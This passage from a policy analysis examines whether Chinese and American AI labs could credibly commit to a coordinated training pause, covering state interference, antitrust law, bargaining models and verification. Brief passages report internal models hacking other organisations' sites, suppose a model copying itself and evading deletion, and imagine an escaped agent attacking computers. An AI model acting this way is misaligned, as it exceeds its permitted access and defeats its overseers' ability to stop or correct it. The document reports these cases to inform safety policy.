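| Laboratories' silence on the slowdown proposal | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | Only that they did not comment |

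The answer to the third question is "yes" or "probably" in nearly every case, so it does little to distinguish between them. The party-state can overrule almost any decision a company makes, so the fact that officials could have stepped in doesn't show that they did.

Refusals are more informative. DeepSeek declined advice from officials, and Moonshot declined the voluntary AIIA commitments. No punishment was reported in either case, but neither company was defying an order. Manus and Meta had no such choice once the review office issued its order. Companies seem to have more room to refuse when officials rely on persuasion than when they use a legal power. The exam halt is a partial exception, because refusing would have looked terrible and a quiet request was probably enough. Companies can also agree and then do little, as the food delivery platforms did.

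The evidence is also uneven, because agencies publish some of their formal orders and approvals, while companies do not have to explain their private decisions and official guidance often leaves no public trace. A researcher who counted only the documented cases would exaggerate the state's role, but would understate it by assuming that a company acted on its own whenever no order was published.

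None of the seven cases clearly shows a Chinese laboratory holding back a frontier model because it thought the model was dangerous, which is what a pause deal would need. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 might qualify, but the company's reasons are unknown. Any view about how such a decision would work is therefore extrapolated from decisions about other things.

### Company and state as one actor

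Leading Chinese AI companies do things that alarm their own regulator, which is evidence against the view some people hold that such a company is an arm of the party-state. If that view were right, it would be pointless to ask whether the company or the state had decided to hold back. Much of the evidence on ownership, intelligence law and the Manus sale does fit it.

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a 154-page report accusing seven Chinese laboratories of passing their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers. Distillation of this kind also puts the customers' requests on an American company's systems. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported on 22 September that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was investigating the two companies over user data they may have exposed.

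According to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), the CAC had summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that CAC staff visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees about how serious the leak was. Officials feared that sensitive military, police and corporate data had reached the Americans. The CAC had not yet decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

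The table shows how many exchanges with Claude, out of a total of about 190 million, Anthropic attributed to each of the five laboratories for which Stan lists figures.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | About 79% |
| Moonshot | About 23 million | About 12% |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | About 6% |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | About 2% |
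| Xiaomi | Just over 400,000 | About 0.2% |

The CAC's focus on DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests that it cared more about Chinese data leaving the country than about distillation, for which Alibaba would have been the obvious company to investigate. DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have risked exposing that data to improve their products, which is hard to explain if officials were directing their work.

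The evidence calls for caution because the accusation comes from an American competitor that wanted its government to act against distillation, and The Information did not name its sources for the news of the inquiry. The American agencies that accused Chinese developers of distillation that month also said that Beijing might have known about it. But officials could have known about the distillation, or even welcomed it, without knowing that real users' requests were going abroad. If so, the companies were serving the state's aim of catching up with the United States while damaging its aim of data security.

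The inquiry also shows how quickly the state can reassert control. *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that other Chinese AI companies began auditing themselves after it started. If one of those companies now stops using a foreign model, it might call the change its own policy, and in a sense that would be true.

Two other examples provide limited evidence of independence. Alibaba kept some models closed while Xi was promoting open source, and laboratory leaders called this a business decision. But other officials were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to advanced models at about the same time, so either choice would have matched some officials' wishes. Firms that resisted selling shares to central and local governments more clearly defied officials' wishes. However, Graylin and colleagues do not name these firms or say how many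 succeeded, so the example shows that companies can resist officials but not how often they succeed.

Treating Chinese companies and the state as a single actor is therefore a poor way to explain how the companies make decisions. It is more useful for deciding what information to share with them, because what DeepSeek learned from an American partner could reach officials even if DeepSeek preferred to keep it private.

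### Autonomy until an issue becomes political

A second view is that Chinese companies run their own affairs until something they do becomes politically important, and then quickly lose control of it. This view fits Zhang's account of regulators who do little until the leadership signals that it wants action. It also fits how laboratory leaders talk about their work.

In January 2026, leading researchers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent discussed their choices at a public event in Beijing, which ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates in part. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, recalled that in 2019 his university laboratory had stopped work on graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, two fields in which it was doing well, to concentrate on large models. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said his team had published an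 early small model after a junior colleague pointed out that students couldn't afford to experiment on bigger ones. He said the team had also added Korean after Korean friends complained that Qwen didn't understand the language.

None of these explanations involves an official. The speakers had reasons to leave officials out, but the details are so ordinary that they are probably true. Tang was also willing to say that China might be falling further behind the United States despite its successful open models.

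Customer demand seemed to limit Lin's team more than officials did. He said delivering existing products took up the vast majority of the team's computing power, whereas American laboratories could put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. If Alibaba trained fewer experimental models next year, the reason might be that more people were using Qwen.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, quoted an answer from his company's chatbot, Kimi, that giving up on artificial general intelligence would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. He said this eight months before Amodei published his proposal and Beijing attacked it. Moonshot's later silence could have many causes, but Yang evidently had doubts about stopping AI development before there was an official line to follow.

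This view is hard to apply because it is difficult to tell beforehand what will become political. If every intervention counts as proof that the issue had become political, the view can explain any intervention but predict very little. A list of likely triggers would make it more useful, and two of the 2026 cases suggest one trigger. Chinese ministries began investigating the sale of Manus less than two weeks after news of the deal broke, and the CAC had summoned the seven laboratories within 12 days of Anthropic's report. Both cases involved an American company gaining something that officials considered Chinese, technology in the first and data in the second.

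Two cases don't establish a rule, and Jack Ma's speech shows that a purely domestic quarrel can be just as dangerous for a company. Still, a deal between Chinese and American laboratories would be political in this sense as soon as it became known. The freedom Tang and Lin described in choosing research topics would be weak evidence of how much freedom they would have to negotiate such a deal.

### Separability by type of decision

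On the third view, whether a company's decision can be separated from state policy depends on the kind of decision. Companies have the most freedom over research priorities and safety spending, and the least over exports, foreign ownership and international agreements. The evidence supports this view better than the other two, though more strongly for some kinds of decision than for others.

The link between company restraint and state policy is strongest on foreign ownership, where the state publicly undid a completed sale. On exports, the October draft would give officials a formal say over private transfers of restricted models, much less say over open releases, and none over API access.

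Research priorities are at the other extreme. No published rule dictates which model a company trains next, and accounts from January 2026 suggest that founders and researchers choose. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia chips shows that a laboratory can reject officials' technical advice when it doesn't work. But officials tried to influence how DeepSeek trained its model, so companies don't fully control even their research once it affects a national goal such as replacing foreign chips.

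The argument that Chinese AI companies are free to decide how much they spend on safety rests mostly on the absence of rules. Nothing in the filing system would stop Alibaba from testing whether its models can help someone make biological weapons, delaying a release by a month or doubling its safety team. But few Chinese companies have publicly done much more than the rules require, so it is hard to know how officials would react if one did.

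International agreements vary more than the third view implies. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, and there is no report that Beijing objected. But those commitments did not require a company to admit inspectors, send engineers abroad or reveal how much computing power it had. Travel limits, data rules or export licences would constrain any agreement that did. A company's freedom to sign would therefore depend on the terms, and it would have the most freedom where compliance was hardest to check.

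The same action can also fall into different categories depending on the reason for it. If DeepSeek cancels its next training run because the last model behaved strangely in tests, that is a research decision, and Liang could probably make it himself. But if he cancels the run because OpenAI has promised to cancel one too, he has made an international agreement about a technology that Beijing considers strategic, and officials would probably expect to be consulted.

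A pause is therefore easier to credit to the company itself when the company stops alone than when it stops in exchange for someone else doing the same. This is awkward for a foreign developer, because only an exchange gives that developer anything in return for stopping.

### Being free to hold back and being able to promise it

Several Chinese laboratories may well be free to be more cautious than the state requires, but it is doubtful that any of them can promise to remain so. Discussions of Chinese companies' autonomy often merge these two claims.

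Moonshot, for example, could finish a model and decide to test it for six months before release. The filing rules would not force it to release the model sooner, and officials might not even know it was finished. But if Moonshot promised an American laboratory that it would wait the full six months, it would also be predicting that the government would let it wait. A ministry might decide in the third month that China needed the model to compete with a new American one, and Moonshot could then break a promise it had meant to keep.

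Some companies are unusually able to resist internal pressure to break a commitment. At DeepSeek, for example, no shareholder could force Liang to abandon a pause, so in that respect his promise may be more reliable than one from a chief executive who answers to a board. But he can't bind the officials who will decide whether his company can list on the stock market, whether his engineers can travel abroad and whether to accept the filing for his next chatbot.

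Officials could also undermine a promise without making the company break it. They could encourage another laboratory to hire DeepSeek's researchers and continue the work, or use the intelligence law to obtain a model that DeepSeek had agreed not to release. In both cases DeepSeek would have kept its promise, but its partner would not have got what it wanted.

None of the seven cases includes officials ordering a developer to resume work or release a model against its will. Officials' formal powers are better suited to blocking work and releases than to compelling them, so a cautious company may be fairly safe from such an order. But no leading Chinese laboratory is known to have stopped work that the state wanted it to continue, so officials have had no occasion to issue one.

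A foreign partner should care more about whether a Chinese company can keep its promise than about how cautious it is now. Current caution is useful to someone deciding whether to buy a laboratory's model or hire its former staff. But a developer that stops its own training in return for a promise is relying on what the other laboratory will do months later, when the temptation to restart may be greater. If the Chinese laboratory resumes early, the foreign one loses the same amount of time whether the founder cheated or obeyed an order.

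Evidence of sincerity therefore has limited value. Timestamped safety tests could convince an American developer that Moonshot had decided to pause for good reasons, but they couldn't show how Chinese officials would react if China began to lose its position in the race because of the pause. Only those officials could give that assurance, by stating publicly that they would not interfere or by joining the agreement themselves.

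State involvement can also make a promise of restraint stronger. Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that Beijing was willing to push companies to moderate their very aggressive competition in export markets. As in food delivery, no single company could credibly promise such restraint alone. If Beijing also wanted a pause in AI, it could hold several labs to it at once.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

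The clearest documented case in 2026 of a government pressing an AI developer to abandon its own limits comes from the United States, which suggests that dependence on the state is not a purely Chinese problem.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that the military and its contractors must be able to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days on 24 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national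 defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they remained fully in force.

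Anthropic then sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures 17 days after the company filed. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that, the day after the Pentagon formally declared the company a security risk, a Pentagon official had written "we are very close here" about a contract.

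The appeals court in Washington reached a different result on the parallel designation. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon, finding that the department had acted because of a contract term it saw as essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also accepted that restrictions built into Claude could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

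Lin's ruling, which also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, remained in effect, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed that case as open in November. Anthropic has therefore kept its two limits, but the Pentagon can still exclude it.

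The contrast with China is sharpest in the courts. Anthropic won a suspension within weeks and forced the government to produce its reasons, a four-page memo. A CAC summons happens outside the courts, and Stan points out that the CAC can act without a court proceeding. No company sued an agency in any of the seven cases. Chinese law allows challenges to some formal decisions, and the 2026 exit regulation requires officials to explain how to contest an exit ban, but an informal instruction given by phone would be much harder to challenge.

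The press also helped make the dispute public. Amodei discussed it in a newspaper interview before the deadline, and both sides explained their positions publicly. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. By contrast, the public knows about the CAC's inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot mainly because unnamed people spoke to an American publication. If a ministry had told DeepSeek in February to drop two safety limits, foreigners might never have learned that the limits existed.

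Anthropic also had a real right to refuse, but using it was expensive. Even Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and the appeals court left it to the president and the defence secretary to balance the risks. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. A company that keeps its limits may therefore affect which supplier does the work more than what the government can do.

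The dispute was about how a customer could use finished models, so it doesn't show how Washington would treat a laboratory that stopped training new ones. The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not use it. Officials who considered using it over two contract terms might consider it again if several leading laboratories stopped work while Trump wanted to win the AI race.

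American developers therefore can't fully guarantee a pause either. Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that they doubted the United States would honour agreements. A Chinese laboratory would be right to ask Anthropic the four questions. Court records and public statements would help the laboratory answer the first two, but it would still have to guess whether the government might reverse a pause.

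## What this means for a pause deal among companies

A pause deal between an American laboratory and a Chinese one could collapse if either government objected, even if the laboratories had agreed on all the terms. Diplomats are familiar with this problem because a leader who signs an agreement abroad usually needs other people at home to accept it.

### Bargaining abroad and winning acceptance at home

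The political scientist Robert Putnam described such negotiations as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988). Negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. Each then has to get it ratified at home. Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision, formal or informal, that the agreement needs to take effect. Ratification need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty.

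A negotiator's win-set is the set of agreements that would win approval at home in a yes-or-no vote. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. A small win-set makes failure more likely, but it also helps a negotiator bargain, because they can say people at home would never accept a worse offer.

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a party could keep its promise but gains by breaking it, from involuntary defection, in which a party can't deliver because ratification has failed. For example, Japan's prime minister Eisaku Sato made President Nixon a promise during a textile dispute and then could not keep it.

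If Moonshot signed a pause deal without Beijing's backing, Chinese officials could still refuse to ratify it. The company would be defecting voluntarily if it secretly trained a new model, and involuntarily if it resumed training on a ministry's orders. Putnam warns that outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, and that a negotiator may pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. A founder who had tired of the pause could blame official guidance for resuming training, and a foreign partner would have no document to check that claim against.

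If Beijing signed a pause deal for its companies, it would need their cooperation and that of the ministries and provinces. Even a sincere order to pause could fail if a city protected its local laboratory. Putnam also objects to treating a government as a single person and suggests writing "the state, they". The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, for example, might consent without committing the CAC or the security services.

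Divisions inside a government can also help a deal. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to lift controls on domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted what foreign governments were asking for, and that the summit helped that minority prevail. Chinese officials who worry about losing control of AI might use a foreign offer in the same way.

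### What a promise is worth

Suppose an American laboratory is deciding whether to pause for six months. It gains 3 if both sides pause, gets 1 if it keeps racing, and loses 2 if it pauses and the Chinese side doesn't. If the Chinese side holds with probability *p*, pausing is worth on average:

3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2

This is more than the 1 it gets from racing only if *p* is above 0.6.

Now suppose the American laboratory's partner is one Chinese company that would keep its promise with probability 0.9 if left alone, and the government would allow it to do so with probability 0.5. The pause then holds with probability 0.45, so the American laboratory keeps racing. Even if the company were certain to keep its promise when left alone, the probability would rise only to 0.5.

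The table compares this with arrangements in which five Chinese companies all have to stop.

| Arrangement | Probability that it holds | Value of pausing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, state may interfere | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.25 | Race |
| Five independent companies, no state interference | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0.95 | Race |
| Five independent companies, state may interfere | 0.59 × 0.5 ≈ 0.30 | −0.52 | Race |
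| One state order that all five obey | 0.8 | 2 | Pause |

State control weakens a single company's promise to pause because it adds another way for the promise to fail, but it can strengthen a collective promise because one order from the state replaces separate decisions by five companies.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions:

- **The companies decide independently.** If the same pressures would make all five hold or break together, the probability could be as high as 0.9 without any order from the state.
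- **One breach ruins the pause.** This is reasonable if any of the five could take the lead. If only four of them matter, the probability is 0.66, which is enough.
- **The state order stops the work.** Beijing could halt the five companies and move their engineers and chips to another laboratory. If there is a 25 percent chance of that, the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and pausing is no better than racing.
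- **A broken promise is expensive.** If the American laboratory could detect a breach quickly and restart, it might lose nothing by pausing alone. It would then pause whenever *p* was above one third, so even the lone company's 0.45 would be enough.

The assumption about moving work is the most doubtful. A company that cheats can use only its own staff and chips, but a state can choose among many laboratories, including military ones that were not part of the deal.

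A Chinese laboratory would have to do the same calculation about the Americans. If four American companies would each keep to the deal with probability 0.9, and Washington would let it stand with probability 0.5, the probability that the American side holds is 0.33. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A Chinese founder who read that would have little reason to raise the estimate.

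### Three designs for a deal

Companies could make a pause deal on their own, make it with their governments' consent, or have their governments make it for them. To compare these options, suppose the chance that Beijing lets a company's promise stand is 0.5 without its public consent and 0.9 with it.

| | Companies alone | Companies with state consent | States bind their companies |
|---|---|---|---|
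| One Chinese company holds | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Five Chinese companies hold | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| Who can respond to a breach | The other companies, by restarting | The other companies, by restarting | Each government, by punishing its own companies |
| Main weakness | Beijing has promised nothing | Nobody makes the companies comply | A state can move the work elsewhere |

On these numbers, consent would be enough for a deal with up to three of the leading Chinese developers. With four, the probability falls just below 0.6, and the American laboratory would want Beijing to enforce the pause. A pause across the whole Chinese industry would therefore need an order.

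Useful consent would have to be specific. It might allow companies to keep the pause for its full length, allow their engineers to meet foreign inspectors, and list the records the inspectors may see. It should also come from a body that can commit the ministries, such as the State Council, because a friendly remark from one agency would be much less useful.

Chinese officials might want something in return. The goodwill gesture Graylin and colleagues heard requested most often in Shanghai was removing Chinese companies from American sanctions and export-control lists. OpenAI can't offer that, so even a deal that starts between companies could soon require the US government's help.

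Binding restrictions on AI companies are less unusual in American policy than they were. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models that the Trump administration created in 2026. It also reports that the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks. Those measures applied to releases, as China's filing rules do, so neither country's system would be enough to stop a training run.

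Before the September talks, Washington suggested a looser arrangement in which American and Chinese laboratories would "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks involving AI, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress. The Center reasonably considers self-policing insufficient for the larger dangers. Still, a proposal from one government to another would give the laboratories some official cover for talking, which they would not have if they started talks on their own.

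### Coordinated pausing

A pause deal also needs a rule for when to stop. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), in which a failed safety test starts the pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also pauses similar models and withholds related research.
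3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume once their models meet agreed safety thresholds.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after their internal models hacked other organisations' sites, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. This resembled part of a pause deal but lacked coordination, because neither company's pause obliged a rival to stop.

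The scheme would run into difficulty as soon as a Chinese member's model failed. Suppose DeepSeek found that its new model could copy itself to other computers and evade attempts to delete it. DeepSeek would have to tell Anthropic about a capability that Chinese officials might consider secret, and officials would probably want to know first. They might also be reluctant to let DeepSeek stop if they thought the capability had military value.

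The American laboratory would worry instead that a developer that was behind could report a failure in order to make the leaders stop, or that one that was ahead could avoid running tests it expected to fail. The scheme therefore depends heavily on who does the testing.

Alaga and Schuett considered four versions, which Felstead assesses under American antitrust law. The last column adds the main difficulty with a Chinese member.

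| Version | How it works | American antitrust risk | Difficulty with a Chinese member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low | It has promised its partners nothing |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to test, notify and pause | Considerable | Officials may not let the contract stand |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor | Uncertain, with an arguable defence | Both governments must trust the auditor |
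| Pausing requirement | The law obliges developers to pause | None for complying | Two governments must adopt matching rules |

### Antitrust law in the United States and China

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They condemn some agreements "per se", without weighing benefits and harms, and normally treat agreements among competitors to restrict output this way. A promise among AI developers to delay models looks very much like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead notes that courts sometimes apply the rule of reason even to these agreements, as the Supreme Court did with college sports, where teams must agree on rules to have any games to sell.

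On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements. Those statements may not be enough to prove an agreement, since executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything.

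*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. The American companies are therefore legally safest if each one's pause doesn't depend on anyone else, but that kind of pause gives a Chinese laboratory no reason to stop.

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work on safety. They may both be right, because sharing test methods carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to limit progress. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate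 suggests.

An antitrust exemption for an actual slowdown has powerful opponents. Some senators tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits.

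By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of the industry agreed. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed another way to organise safety talks.

Article 17 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law explicitly prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or to restrict the development of new technology or products. Article 20 allows exemptions, including for agreements that serve public interests such as environmental protection and disaster relief. It does not list AI safety, but companies could argue that AI safety is also a public interest.

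Whether a pause deal could hold would depend heavily on the market regulator, which also pushed the food delivery companies to restrain their discounts. If Beijing supported the pause, the regulator would be unlikely to treat it as a cartel. If Beijing disliked it, the regulator could order the companies to end their agreement and fine them up to 10 percent of the previous year's sales. Such an order would free DeepSeek's rivals from their promise, and DeepSeek might then see little point in waiting, even though the order would not force it to train a model.

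A Chinese company could also face a lawsuit in America if its promise to pause affected American customers. It would naturally argue that Beijing had compelled it, as the vitamin C producers did. If it expected to need that defence, it would want evidence of a government order, but its partners in the pause would want evidence that it had decided freely. If governments openly required the pause, the company could give the court and its partners the same explanation.

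### Why China would refuse permanent second place

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) that China will not agree to slow down if the deal keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The essay's subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that Washington would drop the threat if China slowed down.

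A threat might work because Beijing compares any deal with what would happen without one. Suppose it values an open race at 1 and a pause that preserves the American lead at 0.5. It will refuse the pause. If Washington can credibly threaten to slow Chinese AI until the race is worth only 0.2 to Beijing, the same pause becomes acceptable. In Putnam's terms, the threat enlarges China's win-set.

A deal reached this way could be fragile. Once Huawei's chips improved enough to make the threat harmless, China would have its old reason to race again. The threat also works only if Beijing believes Washington will lift restrictions in return for a pause. The November rule on renting computing power could be used in bargaining, but only if Chinese officials trusted American promises more than the people at the Shanghai conference did.

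Another possibility is an equal ceiling on capabilities for both countries. Effective Altruism Forum contributor alesziegler considers this the most likely form of any pause because neither country will accept a subordinate position. American developers would reach the ceiling first and wait there while Chinese developers caught up. That would avoid leaving China behind, but the United States would have to give up its lead. Setting the ceiling too high would also be dangerous, since both countries might race to reach it.

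The dispute over second place makes a deal among companies harder in one respect. Moonshot could stay profitable while remaining a year behind OpenAI, and might accept a pause that kept it there. Beijing cares about China's position as well as Moonshot's profits, so it could reject terms that the company liked. American laboratories could not change Beijing's mind by offering to relax chip controls, because only Washington can relax them.

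### What outsiders could check

Verification would be easier if the parties used several imperfect signs together. The table lists the main ones.

| What outsiders could examine | What it might reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, from satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment and power connections | Whether the chips are training a model or answering customers |
| Chip purchases and rentals | How much computing power a company could use | Smuggled chips and use through another company |
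| Released models | New capabilities and, for open-weight models, the parameters | Models the company keeps private |
| Training records and software, on site | Which jobs ran on which chips, and for how long | Work at a location nobody declared |

Nobody can hide a very large data centre for long, but its existence doesn't show whether a company is training models there. DeepSeek could build one in Inner Mongolia to serve its customers while honouring a pause in training. A company could also hide a training run among its customer traffic, especially if it already used thousands of chips for both training and serving customers.

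Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad may be easier to monitor than chips in China. A Malaysian data centre operator knows who its customers are and how many chips they use, and the Malaysian government could require it to report this. American restrictions on such rentals would therefore make a pause harder to verify if they pushed more Chinese training back into China.

Records inside the laboratory would be the best evidence, but Chinese secrecy law would make them the hardest to obtain. The Law on Guarding State Secrets covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence. Since 2023 the Counter-Espionage Law has also covered documents and data related to "national security and interests". Neither law prohibits every inspection, but a DeepSeek manager couldn't be sure that it was safe to show a foreigner a log of chip use. The Data Security Law also requires companies to get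 official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies.

American law would also complicate Chinese inspections of American laboratories, because showing controlled technology to a Chinese inspector can count as an export. Both sides would therefore need their governments' permission, even if the laboratories trusted each other.

Accounting offers an encouraging precedent. For more than a decade, China kept American regulators from fully inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of secrecy. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors examined audit records in Hong Kong that autumn. The companies and their auditors could not have granted that access themselves. Training records are probably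 more sensitive than company accounts, but the case shows that Beijing can relax secrecy rules when it wants what the other side is offering.

The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. Chinese labs could demand the same evidence from their American partners. In a post before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV said Washington should have third parties audit its own companies before asking China to restrict its models.

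The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of that condition, partly because an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That is too generous, because American evaluators invited by American companies might not convince Beijing, and the federal licensing rules were still secret when the Center published its report.

### What company deals could still do

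If governments can overrule the companies and control access to the evidence, deals among companies would be a poor way to secure a long pause in training, but smaller agreements could still be useful.

Companies could set up a channel for urgent warnings. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to reduce dangerous encounters between their navies, though they remained adversaries. Graylin and colleagues report that speakers at the Shanghai conference cited it as a model for AI cooperation without trust. Laboratories could start by agreeing on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked computers in China, a Chinese engineer would then know whom to contact, even if the official channel was slow.

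Shared tests would also help. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, as Felstead describes. An American and a Chinese laboratory could try the same using the access they already sell to customers. This could show whether they measure a danger in the same way, which they would need to do before agreeing to pause when a model fails a test. It would not reveal unreleased models.

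Some people in China seem open to this. Several told Graylin and colleagues, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Judging from these conversations, proposals about criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons would probably fare better than proposals about losing control of AI. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) also saw room for narrow cooperation on the most dangerous risks but thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely.

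A small deal could also reveal how officials behave. Suppose the American laboratory thinks Beijing is equally likely to be tolerant, letting company promises stand with probability 0.9, or intrusive, letting them stand with probability 0.1. The average is the 0.5 used earlier. If one trial deal survives, the chance that Beijing is tolerant rises to:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The next promise would then stand with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Multiplying this by the company's own reliability of 0.9 gives about 0.74, which is enough for the American laboratory to pause.

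A trial agreement can show whether Beijing would tolerate a pause only if officials care about the trial. Beijing would probably allow an exchange of test questions whether or not it would tolerate a pause, so the American laboratory would learn very little from the exchange. The chatbot halt during the university entrance exam is uninformative for the same reason. A better trial would involve something officials might refuse, such as letting a foreign evaluator spend a week inside a Chinese laboratory.

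Small deals also carry risks. A signed statement could reassure the public while both laboratories carried on as before. The American participants would also need to keep the trial within antitrust law, which is a reason to start with incident reports and safety tests. Even a 30-day joint delay to a new model would be an agreement to restrict output, so the companies would be safer waiting for a government to authorise or require the delay.
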